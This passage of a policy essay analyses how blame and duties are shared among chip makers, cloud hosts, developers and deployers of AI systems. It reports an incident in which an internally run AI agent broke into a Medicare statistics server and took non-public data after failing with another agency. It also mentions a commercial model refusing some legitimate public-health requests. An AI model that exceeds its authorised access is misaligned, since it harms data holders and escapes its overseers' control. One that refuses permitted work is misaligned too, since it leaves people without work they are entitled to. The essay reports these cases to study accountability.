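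If the chip maker saw a 2 per cent chance that its processors would help to cause such an arrest, its degree of blame is 0.02, while that of the police, who knew what they were doing, is 1. Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what a party should have known, so the chip maker can't lower its score by ignoring the news. This result is much more sensible, but it depends almost entirely on the estimate of what the chip maker should have known, and the measure still leaves out purpose.

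There is some evidence that people reason as the simpler score suggests. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review by Tim Miller, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than two rival models. But the players all had the same kind of task, so the experiment provides little evidence about a supply chain in which one party chooses the victim and another makes the chips.

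### Whether moral shares follow causal shares

Measuring each supplier's causal contribution more accurately would not help if moral responsibility doesn't follow causal contribution. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein finds it plausible that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but shows how hard it is to say what the proportion is. In one example, two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same man. In one version a single bullet is enough to kill him, and in another he is unusually hardy and it takes both. The assassins do and intend the same things in both versions, so the question is whether their responsibility differs.

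If causing a death means producing it, each assassin fully causes the death when one bullet is enough, but only partly causes it when the man is hardy and both bullets are needed. This is reversed if causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens, because either assassin could have saved the hardy man by not shooting. Bernstein supports this second reading with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one soldier saves them all by refusing. She finds no principled rule for choosing between the readings, and argues that no leading theory of causation captures the differences that matter morally.

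Each of the two hosts is like the assassin whose one bullet is enough, and the chip maker is like the soldier whose refusal would have saved everyone. The hosts score so low because the table uses the difference-making reading. Someone who thinks of causing as producing could reply that each host ran the whole system, and that its score shouldn't fall because the police hired a second host. A host's score also depends on luck, since host A can't control whether the police also hire host B, just as an assassin can't control how hardy his victim is.

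In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) argues that praise and blame depend only on factors internal to the agent, such as control and awareness, and not on what the agent causes. On this view, two chip makers that sell equally carelessly are equally to blame, even if the police use one company's processors and a shopping assistant runs on the other's.

Demirtas writes about individuals, so applying his view to companies takes an extra step, but the view has a clear advantage here because nobody has to work out what fraction of an arrest a processor caused. The obvious objection is that the arrested man has a complaint against the company whose chips the police used and none against the other. Demirtas can accept much of this, because he thinks people may owe reparations for a harm without being morally responsible for it. It seems reasonable, then, to use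 causal facts to help identify which companies might owe this victim something, and to judge how much blame each deserves more by its knowledge, control and purpose.

A fair division of the £100,000 would therefore start with fault. Suppose a court can recover only £60,000 from the police. The chip maker had no reason to suspect anything, so it pays nothing. The developer and host B were careless, while host A read a newspaper report about the arrests and carried on. The court might order A to pay £20,000 and the other two £10,000 each. The exact ratio is a matter of judgment, and another court might reasonably make A pay three times as much as B. But the companies more at fault pay more, the victim recovers his whole loss, and anyone who objects can point to the fact they think the court misjudged.

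### "Another company would have sold it"

Host A may object to paying anything because host B would have done the work anyway. A could be claiming either that it did not contribute to the arrest or that refusing the work would have been pointless.

If A means that it did not contribute, it is wrong by Thompson's rule about replaceable suppliers, and the formal measure gives the excuse little support either. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may imagine Billy throwing and missing when his aim is perfect. A host that serves the police while a rival is ready to replace it is in Suzy's position. The rival's readiness might halve the host's score but can't reduce it to 0.

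Whether anyone seems responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. Thompson notes that no one in particular may seem to have caused "the environmental harm" from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, host A can be responsible for transcribing this man's calls, even if the police would have found some dissidents without the host's help.

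The claim that refusal would have been pointless deserves more attention because it bears on what A ought to have done, but it needs evidence. A should be able to name a rival that was able and willing to take the contract. If the rival would have needed six weeks to start, A's refusal would have delayed the arrests by six weeks. The excuse is also stronger at some layers than at others. A host with twenty competitors may often be replaceable, but the chip maker in our example can't use the excuse, because the police have no other source of chips.

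Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest another reason why being one of many contributors seems to excuse people. When a thousand companies pollute the same river, pollution starts to look normal and it becomes harder for any one company to behave well, which might excuse each of them a little. Similarly, a cloud host may deserve some allowance for pressure if all its rivals serve the police, but not much if nine of its ten rivals have turned the police down.

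Even when the excuse that refusing would change nothing is true of each host separately, it is false of the two together. Neither host's refusal achieves anything while the other stays, but if both refuse, the police have no system. Besides carrying on or refusing alone, A could therefore have publicly supported a rule that bound both hosts.

### Harm that nobody fully answers for

Sometimes every party seems to have a good excuse. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, study when this can happen. On their account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if they can act autonomously, their conduct helped cause that feature, and they had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute to it. If nobody meets all three conditions for a feature, there is a responsibility void. Responsibility is *fragmented* when different people are responsible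 for different features of an outcome.

Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee that must choose between Alice, Ben and Charlie. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chairman breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to bring about the hiring of a social choice theorist, and could have made that less likely by voting for Charlie, but she is not responsible for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for every aspect of the result.

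Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure without a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do, can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. They would accept fragmentation, because voids let culpable managers avoid responsibility and give nobody a reason to prevent the next disaster. But under fragmentation, comparing two people who are responsible for different features of an outcome requires judging how much each feature matters, and anyone who wants to escape blame can dispute that judgement.

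The theorem covers individuals who understand their situation and whose alternatives are all reasonable. It shows that a void or fragmentation can arise, but some decisions will produce neither. It applies to companies only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close because no company in an AI supply chain can force every outcome. Assigning each party a percentage of the responsibility for the arrest would hide most of the differences in what each is responsible for. If the arrested man was innocent, the police may be responsible for arresting him without checking, the developer for a model that misheard his name, and host A for keeping the system running after a warning.

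True responsibility voids may be rarer than they look. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither could have made a better guess, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet. But they could have agreed on the place beforehand. Similarly, a developer may assume that the deployer will test a model for errors in a regional dialect, while the deployer assumes that the developer already has. Each assumption might be reasonable on the day of the arrest. But if either company could have asked the other when they signed the contract, its failure to ask fills at least part of the void.

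### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

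OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar assurance from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, which he qualified with "at this stage". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

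Theories of complicity are hard to apply to the break-in because they require a principal wrongdoer, and nobody seems to have intended it. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most philosophers think AI systems can't be responsible for anything because they lack freedom and the ability to act for reasons. If so, the agent was not a wrongdoer and OpenAI can't have been its accomplice. Demirtas concludes that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, since the system's behavior is at most a consequence of what people do.

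But people at OpenAI are responsible for their own decisions, including the decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards when it could reach outside websites. If that was careless, OpenAI is the principal wrongdoer, as both developer and deployer. The companies that supplied its chips and servers would be complicit only if they knew, or should have known, that it was running agents in this way. They would not be complicit under Kutz's test, because they had no joint project of breaking into anything. Unless they had received a specific warning, they probably would not be complicit under Lepora and Goodin's test either. A theory of complicity therefore adds very little here to an ordinary judgement about negligence.

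Whether OpenAI was negligent depends partly on whether it should have expected this kind of accident. The agent's failed attempt to get data from the other agency suggests that the break-in was not entirely unforeseeable, and automatic monitoring that caught the first attempt might have prevented the second. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. Nobody had read every log because there were so many runs, but that doesn't explain why the company was running more agents than it could watch.

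OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and sent its warning to an email address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI's email.

Responsibility here is fragmented in Braham and van Hees's sense. OpenAI should answer for the break-in and for its own delay. Services Australia should answer for how slowly it passed the warning on, and for the flaw in its website if a reasonable check would have found it. The flaw doesn't make OpenAI any less to blame, just as a bad lock doesn't excuse a burglar. The agency's slowness in September can't have contributed to the break-in in June. A split such as "OpenAI 80 per cent, Services Australia 20 per cent" would be less useful than a list of what each did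 wrong, because each has different things to fix.

### Responsibility for changing the arrangements

When a disaster exceeds the sum of the individual faults, Thompson considers who is responsible for the design of the organisation. Someone who knows about a dangerous arrangement and has the power to change it can be to blame for the harm it later causes, however many other people are involved.

Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame. Its report used phrases such as "Information was not shared", which left reformers unable to tell whether an official had done a job badly or the job was badly designed. By contrast, the inquiries into the Gulf oil spill identified a clear design fault in one agency, which had to both promote drilling and regulate its safety. The government later split the agency into three.

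Thompson thinks an organisation's overseers should be both knowledgeable and independent, but admits that the two can conflict. The people who know most about oil drilling, for example, tend to come from the industry. OpenAI would face the same difficulty if it appointed someone to approve internet access for agents without the usual safeguards. That person would need to understand the research but should not report to the team that wants the results. Services Australia could similarly name someone who must act on security warnings within hours.

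Thompson's proposal works best inside one organisation, or where a government can give orders to several. It helps less with harms that come from the normal working of a whole industry. The political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed a "social connection model" of responsibility for such harms in 2006, using sweatshops as her example. As Buddeberg explains, Young thought that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it. She meant this forward-looking responsibility to supplement blame and liability. What each person should do depends on their position and power. Even the exploited workers share the responsibility, because they know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to change them, though they often need support from others.

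Buddeberg applies this to the people who label data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. She draws on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. AI users rarely know about this work, and Buddeberg points out that AI is much harder to avoid than cheap clothes. Following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she also argues that everyone shares responsibility for discovering such problems and for publicly discussing both the problems and whether existing rules are good enough.

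Young's model suits problems that no company can solve alone. The two hosts that can stop the police only by acting together have a reason to seek a common rule, whether or not either is to blame for the current situation. But Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to do anything. Young's appeal to power partly answers this, since a chip maker with few competitors can do more than a worker who labels data. It would still help to follow Thompson and name the people who have to act.

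Companies could also misuse Young's model. A firm that knowingly built software for finding dissidents might try to deflect blame by saying that "society as a whole" must reflect on surveillance. The model doesn't excuse the firm, because shared responsibility is added to blame and doesn't replace it. The firm first owes compensation to the dissidents who were imprisoned with its software's help, and it may well also owe the public some help with better rules.

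## Deciding whether chip makers and cloud hosts have duties of their own

A cloud host is to blame for not checking a customer only if it had a duty to check. Some people think infrastructure providers have no such duty and should serve anyone who pays, leaving crime to the police. Others think companies that control something wrongdoers need should keep it from them.

These views overlap, because few people deny that a provider has a duty not to help with a grave wrong it knows about. The manager who renewed the contract after discovering that his customer was a police front broke that duty. The main dispute is over whether a provider must also watch for such wrongs, as banks must watch for money laundering.

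### The case for neutrality

On the neutral view, cloud hosting is so necessary that nobody's access to it should depend on the owner's opinion of them. Hospitals keep patient records in rented data centres, and a shop whose cloud account closes may be unable to take payments that afternoon. Unlike a power company, a cloud host can easily close a single account, but a defender of neutrality can reply that this makes the host more dangerous, because it can ruin one customer while losing almost nothing itself.

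American courts have sometimes treated companies that carry other people's material more leniently than those that select it. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes two early cases about defamatory messages on online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, which doesn't edit what it sells, and held that it was not liable because it had no reason to know about the defamation. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy like a newspaper, which exposed it to more liability, because it advertised itself as a family service and screened out offensive messages.

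The law can protect companies that check their customers, though a defender of neutrality might conclude that a host shouldn't start judging them because it will then have to answer for everyone it lets through. Congress overturned the Prodigy rule in 1996. The new law shields online services both when they fail to act on unlawful content and when they restrict access to it (Laidlaw, 2010, *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*).

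Infrastructure providers also can't easily tell good uses from bad ones. A processor does much the same arithmetic for a hospital as for a secret police force. Even a host that read the transcript of every tapped call might not know whether the police had a warrant or whether the callers were kidnappers. Asking more questions would help with some customers, but a ministry can lie and support its answers with convincing paperwork.

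Mistakes also add up when a host has many customers. Suppose the host with 50 unknown wrongdoers among its 100,000 customers screens everyone with software that flags 90 per cent of wrongdoers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 45 wrongdoers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so about 96 per cent of the flagged accounts will belong to innocent people. If the host fears having to pay damages, it might close them all, just as an internet provider might cut off 19 innocent households along with one copier.

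Some of those customers will be newspapers or campaign groups. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* argues that free speech increasingly depends on privately owned digital infrastructure, so the old picture of governments censoring speakers directly is incomplete. Laidlaw objects that theories of gatekeeping have treated customers as possible wrongdoers and neglected their rights. She adds that private gatekeepers have no mandate to serve the public interest and don't follow the norms of public service. An interior ministry could also use a host's duty to police customers to demand that it cut off dissidents. If the wrongdoer is a government, a host that refuses it service may seem to be overruling the state.

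Finally, preventing crime costs money, and it may seem unfair to make a company that committed no crime pay for it. *Beware of the Watchdog*, a paper about auditors, lawyers and securities analysts, argues that making such intermediaries liable can be unfair and can also have bad consequences.

These are good arguments against making every host monitor every customer, especially where speech is concerned. They are a much weaker defense for a host that already has leaked documents about a ministry's arrests, because that host can identify the wrongdoer without screening software and close that account without putting 1,000 innocent customers at risk.

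### The case for special duties

The opposing case begins with the dominance of a few companies in both advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing, which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Processors are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, such as a developer's algorithms, which fit on a memory stick. A hall full of processors is hard to hide, the owner can deny people access to them, and anyone with the records can count how many a customer used and for how long.

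Each large host serves many AI companies, so one rule at the host, such as a requirement that developers secure their models against theft, can reach all of them. Heim and colleagues also think controls applied through cloud hosts can be more precise than export controls on chips, because a host can adjust or withdraw a service after the contract begins.

The ability to stop a harm can create a duty to stop it, even for someone who didn't cause it. A passer-by who can save a drowning child by getting her shoes wet ought to do so, although she didn't push him in. A host that can prevent 80 wrongful arrests by closing one account seems to have at least as strong a duty, since its own machines run the system that picks the victims. The duty weakens as the sacrifice grows, so nobody would expect the passer-by to spend her life patrolling rivers for drowning children.

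The arguments on both sides are stronger when a supplier is hard to replace. If only one company makes the chips a police force needs, its refusal to sell can keep the police from getting them, but a mistaken refusal can also leave a hospital with no other supplier. If there are twenty suppliers, either customer can buy from another, so one company's refusal matters less. A company with few rivals therefore has more reason both to act against serious wrongdoers and to hear a customer's side before cutting it off.

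### Kraakman's conditions

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant, for example, can stop some frauds by refusing to sign the accounts. Zittrain reproduces the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's four conditions for when the law should impose this liability. Kraakman wrote them about white-collar crime, but they apply well to chips and data centres.

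The misconduct must be serious and must be something that feasible penalties can't deter. A secret police force meets this condition because it has little to fear from courts that its own government controls. A local company that pads its invoices doesn't, because its victims can sue.

A duty for gatekeepers is also justified only if they lack enough private incentive to act. Cloud hosts already try to detect customers who pay with stolen credit cards, because they lose money on them. But when a government ministry uses AI harmfully and pays its bills, the host's only private incentive to act is fear of bad publicity.

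The next condition is that gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers. Many proposed duties for hosts are hard to justify under this condition. Suppose five hosts could run the police's system and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the police have a 41 per cent chance of finding a host. If a single chip maker controlled the supply and was equally likely to refuse, the police would have only a 10 per cent chance of getting chips. And if the police already own enough processors and can download a suitable model, no host's refusal will stop them.

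Kraakman's last condition is that legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. This again favours checks on a few risky services over checks on everyone. Suppose four of a host's 400 bulk transcription customers eavesdrop illegally. If the host applies the screening software described earlier only to these 400, the software should flag three or four eavesdroppers and about four innocent firms, few enough for one employee to telephone in a day.

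Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, so even a gatekeeper that meets all four conditions might do more harm than good. That burden depends partly on what the gatekeeper has to do. Zittrain describes three roles from Kraakman's work: a whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone uses a long relationship with a client to monitor and influence its conduct. A chip maker can act as a bouncer by refusing buyers that won't allow inspections. A host can chaperone its largest customers, but hardly its smallest. Whistleblowing achieves little when the authorities are the wrongdoers, although a host could tell foreign regulators or the public.

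The gatekeeper argument therefore works best for tools that are useful for surveillance and for large orders of scarce chips, and badly for ordinary storage. But a host can't use these conditions to excuse knowingly serving the police. The conditions concern when a company should have to prevent others' misconduct, and a host that knowingly transcribes the calls is taking part in it. The host should stop even if the police could easily find another.

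### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out duties for companies in every industry. The political scientist John Ruggie was their main author, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. The principles are not a treaty and create no legal liability by themselves, but many companies have promised to follow them.

Under Principle 13, a company's duty depends on how it is connected to the harm. A host *causes* a harm if it secretly sells its customers' files. It *contributes* to a harm if it helps a ministry transcribe dissidents' calls, knowing that the ministry is persecuting them. It is *directly linked* to a harm if the ministry keeps its arrest list in the host's ordinary storage service and has given the host no reason for suspicion.

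A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help put things right. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should still try to prevent or reduce it, but the Principles don't require it to compensate the victims. It should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does. If it has too little, it should look for more, perhaps by joining other suppliers. The storage host may be blameless when it discovers the list, but it still has to act. Theories of complicity are mostly about whether a supplier is to blame, so they can leave out a duty that arises without fault.

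The border between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it is vague, and Ruggie later described the two as lying on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. A host that is only linked to the harm in January may be contributing to it by June if it has learned about the arrests and done nothing.

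Ruggie's factors resemble Lepora and Goodin's, but the one about efforts to reduce harm is new. It is also slightly odd, because a host's actions in June can't change whether it helped with an arrest in January. The factor makes more sense for a continuing practice, since a host that restricts the ministry's access in June contributes less to July's arrests.

The use of Amazon's transcription service to monitor telephone calls from American prisons shows how the continuum works. In November 2021 journalists at the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that LEO Technologies, a Californian company, was using the service in its monitoring system, Verus. Verus analysed more than 10,000 hours of calls a month for one county's jails, and officials could search the transcripts for keywords. Some searches may have exposed gang activity, but an Alabama prison facing a lawsuit over its conditions used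 Verus to look for evidence to help its defence.

Prisoners have less right to privacy than other people, so monitoring their calls isn't always wrong. If the Alabama search was an abuse, though, Amazon was more than distantly linked to it. Its service turned speech into searchable text, which is the difficult part of eavesdropping on thousands of people. Amazon had also endorsed LEO as one of 35 companies with special competence in public safety and disaster response. An endorsement encourages a business and suggests that somebody at Amazon had looked at what LEO did. Whether Amazon came closer to contributing to the abuse would depend on what it did after the journalists published their report.

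### More specific services and continuing relationships

The legal scholar Vivek Krishnamurthy argues that a host has greater duties when its service is more specific. A host that sells face recognition or transcription has more reason to know how people might abuse its service than one that rents out raw computing power. Krishnamurthy therefore thinks that, other things being equal, hosts that offer ready-made tools are more likely to contribute to their customers' abuses than those that offer only computing power.

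The two kinds of host should also look for different risks. According to Krishnamurthy, a host of ready-made tools should assess each tool separately, and then what customers could do by combining them. Transcription, translation and keyword analysis may each be harmless, but together they let a small firm monitor conversations in several languages. The host should also consider selling its riskiest tools only to customers it has vetted. It could borrow know-your-customer checks from banking and examine some customers more closely because of their country, industry or volume of use.

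A cloud host that rents out raw computing power should pay special attention to where it builds. In December 2020 Google announced a cloud data centre in Saudi Arabia, and human rights groups feared that the government could access people's data. Snapchat's owner, one of the expected customers, said it would store only public content there. Google said it assessed human rights before building in new countries, but it went ahead with the centre. A duty to assess locations is of little use unless an assessment can sometimes lead a company not to build.

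Krishnamurthy also contrasts hosts with companies that sell equipment. After selling a router, a company may owe the buyer only service and support. A host keeps the machines, continues to supply power and software, and bills for each month's use, so it keeps getting new information about the customer and new chances to act on it. A host may also have considerable leverage. LEO would have had to reprogram much of Verus to move it from Amazon to another host, so it would have found it hard to ignore a threat from Amazon to end the service.

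Advanced chips mostly fit the description of equipment, but not completely. A processor designed for AI is more specific than an ordinary one, but the seller learns only that the buyer wants to do AI, not what it will use the AI for, such as arresting people. Most of a chip maker's duties therefore fall before the sale. However, a customer that spends billions of dollars on Nvidia servers over several years has something close to a continuing relationship with the company, which can refuse further orders even if it can't recall the servers it has already sold.

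Hosted general-purpose models are a problem for the specificity argument. It would seem to imply that a language model's supplier owes less than a transcription tool's supplier, because a language model has no fixed function. But a transcription tool only gives the police text, while a language model can read that text, summarise it and suggest whom to arrest. It seems better to judge a service both by how much it reveals about the customer's purpose and by how much of the harmful task it can do. A language model can do enough of the task to justify precautions, even though the sale itself reveals little about the customer's purpose.

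Who should take those precautions depends on who runs the model. A developer that serves its own model can look for signs of misuse in the requests it receives. When the model runs in a host's data centre and the developer can't see the requests, as with Claude in GOV.UK Chat, only the host or the deployer could check for misuse. If the deployer is the secret police, that leaves only the host, which would have to weigh the risk against other users' privacy. It might reasonably limit itself to automated checks for a few serious abuses.

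Daniel Trusilo and David Danks take a different approach to general-purpose products. Writing about civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, they argue that everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle is morally responsible for its reasonably foreseeable uses, regardless of intent. They think older analyses of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, don't fit AI well because AI multiplies the power of other technologies. For instance, a program that recognises objects in photographs can make drones, cameras and satellites more useful to an army.

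Trusilo and Danks suggest developers could reduce their responsibility by testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, putting a hidden digital mark in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and monitoring and reporting how the system is used in conflict. These steps are sensible for a developer, but a chip maker trains none of its customers' models, so only monitoring and reporting would be of much use to it.

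Foreseeing a kind of misuse plausibly creates a duty to take proportionate precautions against it. A company's responsibility for a particular attack would then depend on whether those precautions would have revealed or prevented it. A large chip maker can foresee that some army will misuse some of its processors, but that alone doesn't make it responsible for every such use, just as a host isn't complicit merely because it is sure that some of its customers are criminals.

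### Four jobs for cloud hosts

Heim and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for what cloud hosts should do. They propose that a host act as a *securer*, a *record keeper*, a *verifier* and sometimes an *enforcer*. Other industries, such as airlines, already do similar work. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

As a securer, the host protects a developer's models and data from thieves and saboteurs. Hosts already have commercial reasons to do this, since customers want their secrets kept safe. Heim and colleagues add that the developer shares the work, because a secure data centre is little help if the developer's own staff are careless with passwords.

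As a record keeper, the host records who its customers are and how much computing they use. Hosts already collect much of this information for billing. If a customer later does harm, investigators can use the records to trace the account to a real person or company. Heim and colleagues propose that the host should often keep the information until a government has legal authority to demand it.

A host acting as a verifier checks customers' identities and some of their activities. Heim and colleagues think a host can probably tell, without reading a customer's data, whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the job uses. The host would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. An enforcer also restricts customers that break the rules, for example by refusing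 to run a model that lacks a required licence.

These jobs suit a government that has rules for hosts to help enforce. Heim and colleagues' main example was a 2023 US executive order on AI, which the government has since revoked. Without such a law, a host that acts as an enforcer must write the rules itself, which is what defenders of neutrality fear. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of firms that regulators require to inspect and discipline other businesses, warns that this arrangement, if badly designed, creates a large area of unaccountable authority. Without a law, security and record keeping are much easier to defend than enforcement, because they don't require the host to decide who deserves service.

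Heim and colleagues also limit their proposal to the few companies that train or run the most advanced models, partly to protect everyone else's privacy. Repression can need much less computing. If one processor can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, the police's front company could use it to transcribe its 20,000 hours of calls in a little over eight days. A host looking for customers with thousands of processors would never notice. The host would have to look at which service the company bought, as Krishnamurthy recommends.

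Heim and colleagues' main proposal doesn't cover services that sell access to a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that the four jobs can be extended to these services, but that nobody has worked out how. A training customer is usually a large company that signs up for a long job, while a hosted model may receive huge numbers of small requests from programs. Checking individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy than measuring a training job does. And people can run downloaded models on their own machines, without a host. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A host's duties may therefore do more to stop a small eavesdropping firm than a wealthy secret police force.

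### Nvidia's commitments to the White House

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards with President Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards included independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems. Nvidia, a chip maker, made the same promises as the model developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

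According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

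The five commitments require very little of Nvidia as a chip maker. Nvidia also develops AI models, and a team that monitors model safety could spend all its time on those. None of the commitments mentions checking who buys chips, finding missing ones or refusing a suspicious customer. An auditor could approve Nvidia's models without learning about Megaspeed. The commitments also do little about cloud hosting. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies. Google is, but it could meet every deadline without changing how it treats its cloud customers.

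Nvidia could still apply the promises to its chip business. Its auditor could choose 20 large buyers, compare Nvidia's deliveries with the processors in their data centres, and report any buyer that refused to cooperate. The board committee could then ask why sales to that buyer had continued. This would deal with a risk that chip makers are unusually well placed to reduce, without requiring Nvidia to know what anyone was computing.

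A voluntary promise also creates a moral duty, even if no court will enforce it. If Nvidia hired no auditor by the deadline, people could fairly criticise it for breaking its word. These commitments don't include a promise to track its chips, so any duty to do that has to come from Nvidia's ability to prevent smuggling, its knowledge that smuggling happens, and the law.

### The duties of each layer

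A provider's duties are least controversial when it knows who the wrongdoer is, or when it can take a precaution without judging its customers. They become more controversial as it has to search more widely, read more private material or make rules that no government has made.

| Layer | Plausible duty | How contested |
|---|---|---|
| All infrastructure providers | Stop helping a customer they know is committing a grave wrong | Little in principle; more when stopping would hurt innocent people or the customer is a government |
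| Chip maker | Check large buyers and resellers, and withhold further orders from those that refuse inspection | Little where export controls apply; moderately elsewhere |
| Chip maker | Find out what every final user does with its chips | Heavily, because it loses sight of them after resale |
| Host of raw computing | Secure its data centres and keep basic records of customers and usage | Little, apart from how long to keep records and who may see them |
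| Host of raw computing | Assess human rights risks before building in a country | Little about assessing; heavily about when to stay away |
| Host of raw computing | Verify what the largest AI developers are doing and restrict those that break rules | Moderately if a law sets the rules; heavily if the host writes them |
| Host of ready-made tools | Assess each tool, vet buyers of risky ones and question strange patterns of use | Moderately, because of cost and mistaken refusals |
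| Host of a general-purpose model | Check for grave misuse when the developer can't see the requests | Heavily, because of users' privacy |
| All infrastructure providers | Compensate victims of harms to which they are only directly linked | Heavily; the UN Guiding Principles don't require it |

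## Writing the duties into contracts

A host that should question its bulk transcription customers can do so more easily if their contracts require them to answer. A contract can also specify in advance what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory. But it binds only the parties that sign it, and an AI supply chain is a series of separate contracts, each between adjacent companies.

Cloud hosts negotiate terms only with their largest customers. A host can impose a new duty on a three-person firm by editing the standard terms on its website, while a government can insist on its own terms. As a result, the strictest clauses often bind the customers that could do the least harm.

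### Permitted uses and special terms

Most suppliers begin by saying what the customer may not do. Amazon's acceptable-use policy for its cloud prohibits illegal activity and use "to violate the rights of others". Google has a similar policy, and its standard cloud terms also exclude uses, such as weaponry, that "would reasonably be expected to lead to death, personal injury" or damage to property. Model developers tend to be more specific about what their product can't do well. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's customers agree to avoid certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

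A clause like this lets the supplier end the contract without proving a crime, and the customer can't claim it wasn't warned. The weakness of Amazon's and Google's wording is that it relies on law. An interior ministry that has made dissent a crime can arrest dissidents without doing anything illegal. And "the rights of others" seems to refer to rights that national courts readily enforce, such as copyright, which would not help a dissident whose own courts are against him. A better clause would name the prohibited conduct, such as using the service to select people for arrest because of their politics or religion. The host could then apply the clause without interpreting the ministry's law.

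A prohibition also shows that the supplier foresaw the misuse. If a host bans political surveillance but never checks a customer that transcribes 20,000 hours of other people's calls a month, the host's terms are evidence that it knew of the risk.

A cloud host can set stricter terms for risky tools without applying them to ordinary storage customers. In early 2022 Amazon's terms for Rekognition, its face-recognition tool, barred some police uses altogether. They also required training for officers who used it "in making decisions that could impact civil liberties or equivalent human rights". The host has to study a tool before it can write such terms. Google did this in 2019, when it hired a consultancy to assess the human rights risks of a tool for recognising celebrities.

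Customers can avoid special terms by building the tool themselves. Clearview AI, a small company, collected more than 10 billion pictures of faces from social media to train its own face-recognition system. Terms written for Rekognition would not have applied to a company that built such a system on rented servers.

Special terms can also loosen the rules for a customer with unusual needs. Anthropic's policy for the US Department of Defense allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which its commercial policy restricted. The need for such terms became clear in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service so that the agency could do its work on diseases.

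### Terms for the customer's own customers

A supplier often has no direct contact with the people who use its product, so it asks its customer to pass the rules on to them. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, compares a company that builds a service on someone else's model to a car dealership. The dealership has to follow the manufacturer's terms and put them into rental agreements that drivers can understand. Anthropic relied on this kind of arrangement with the Defense Department, which got Claude through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to the usage policy that applied to the department's work.

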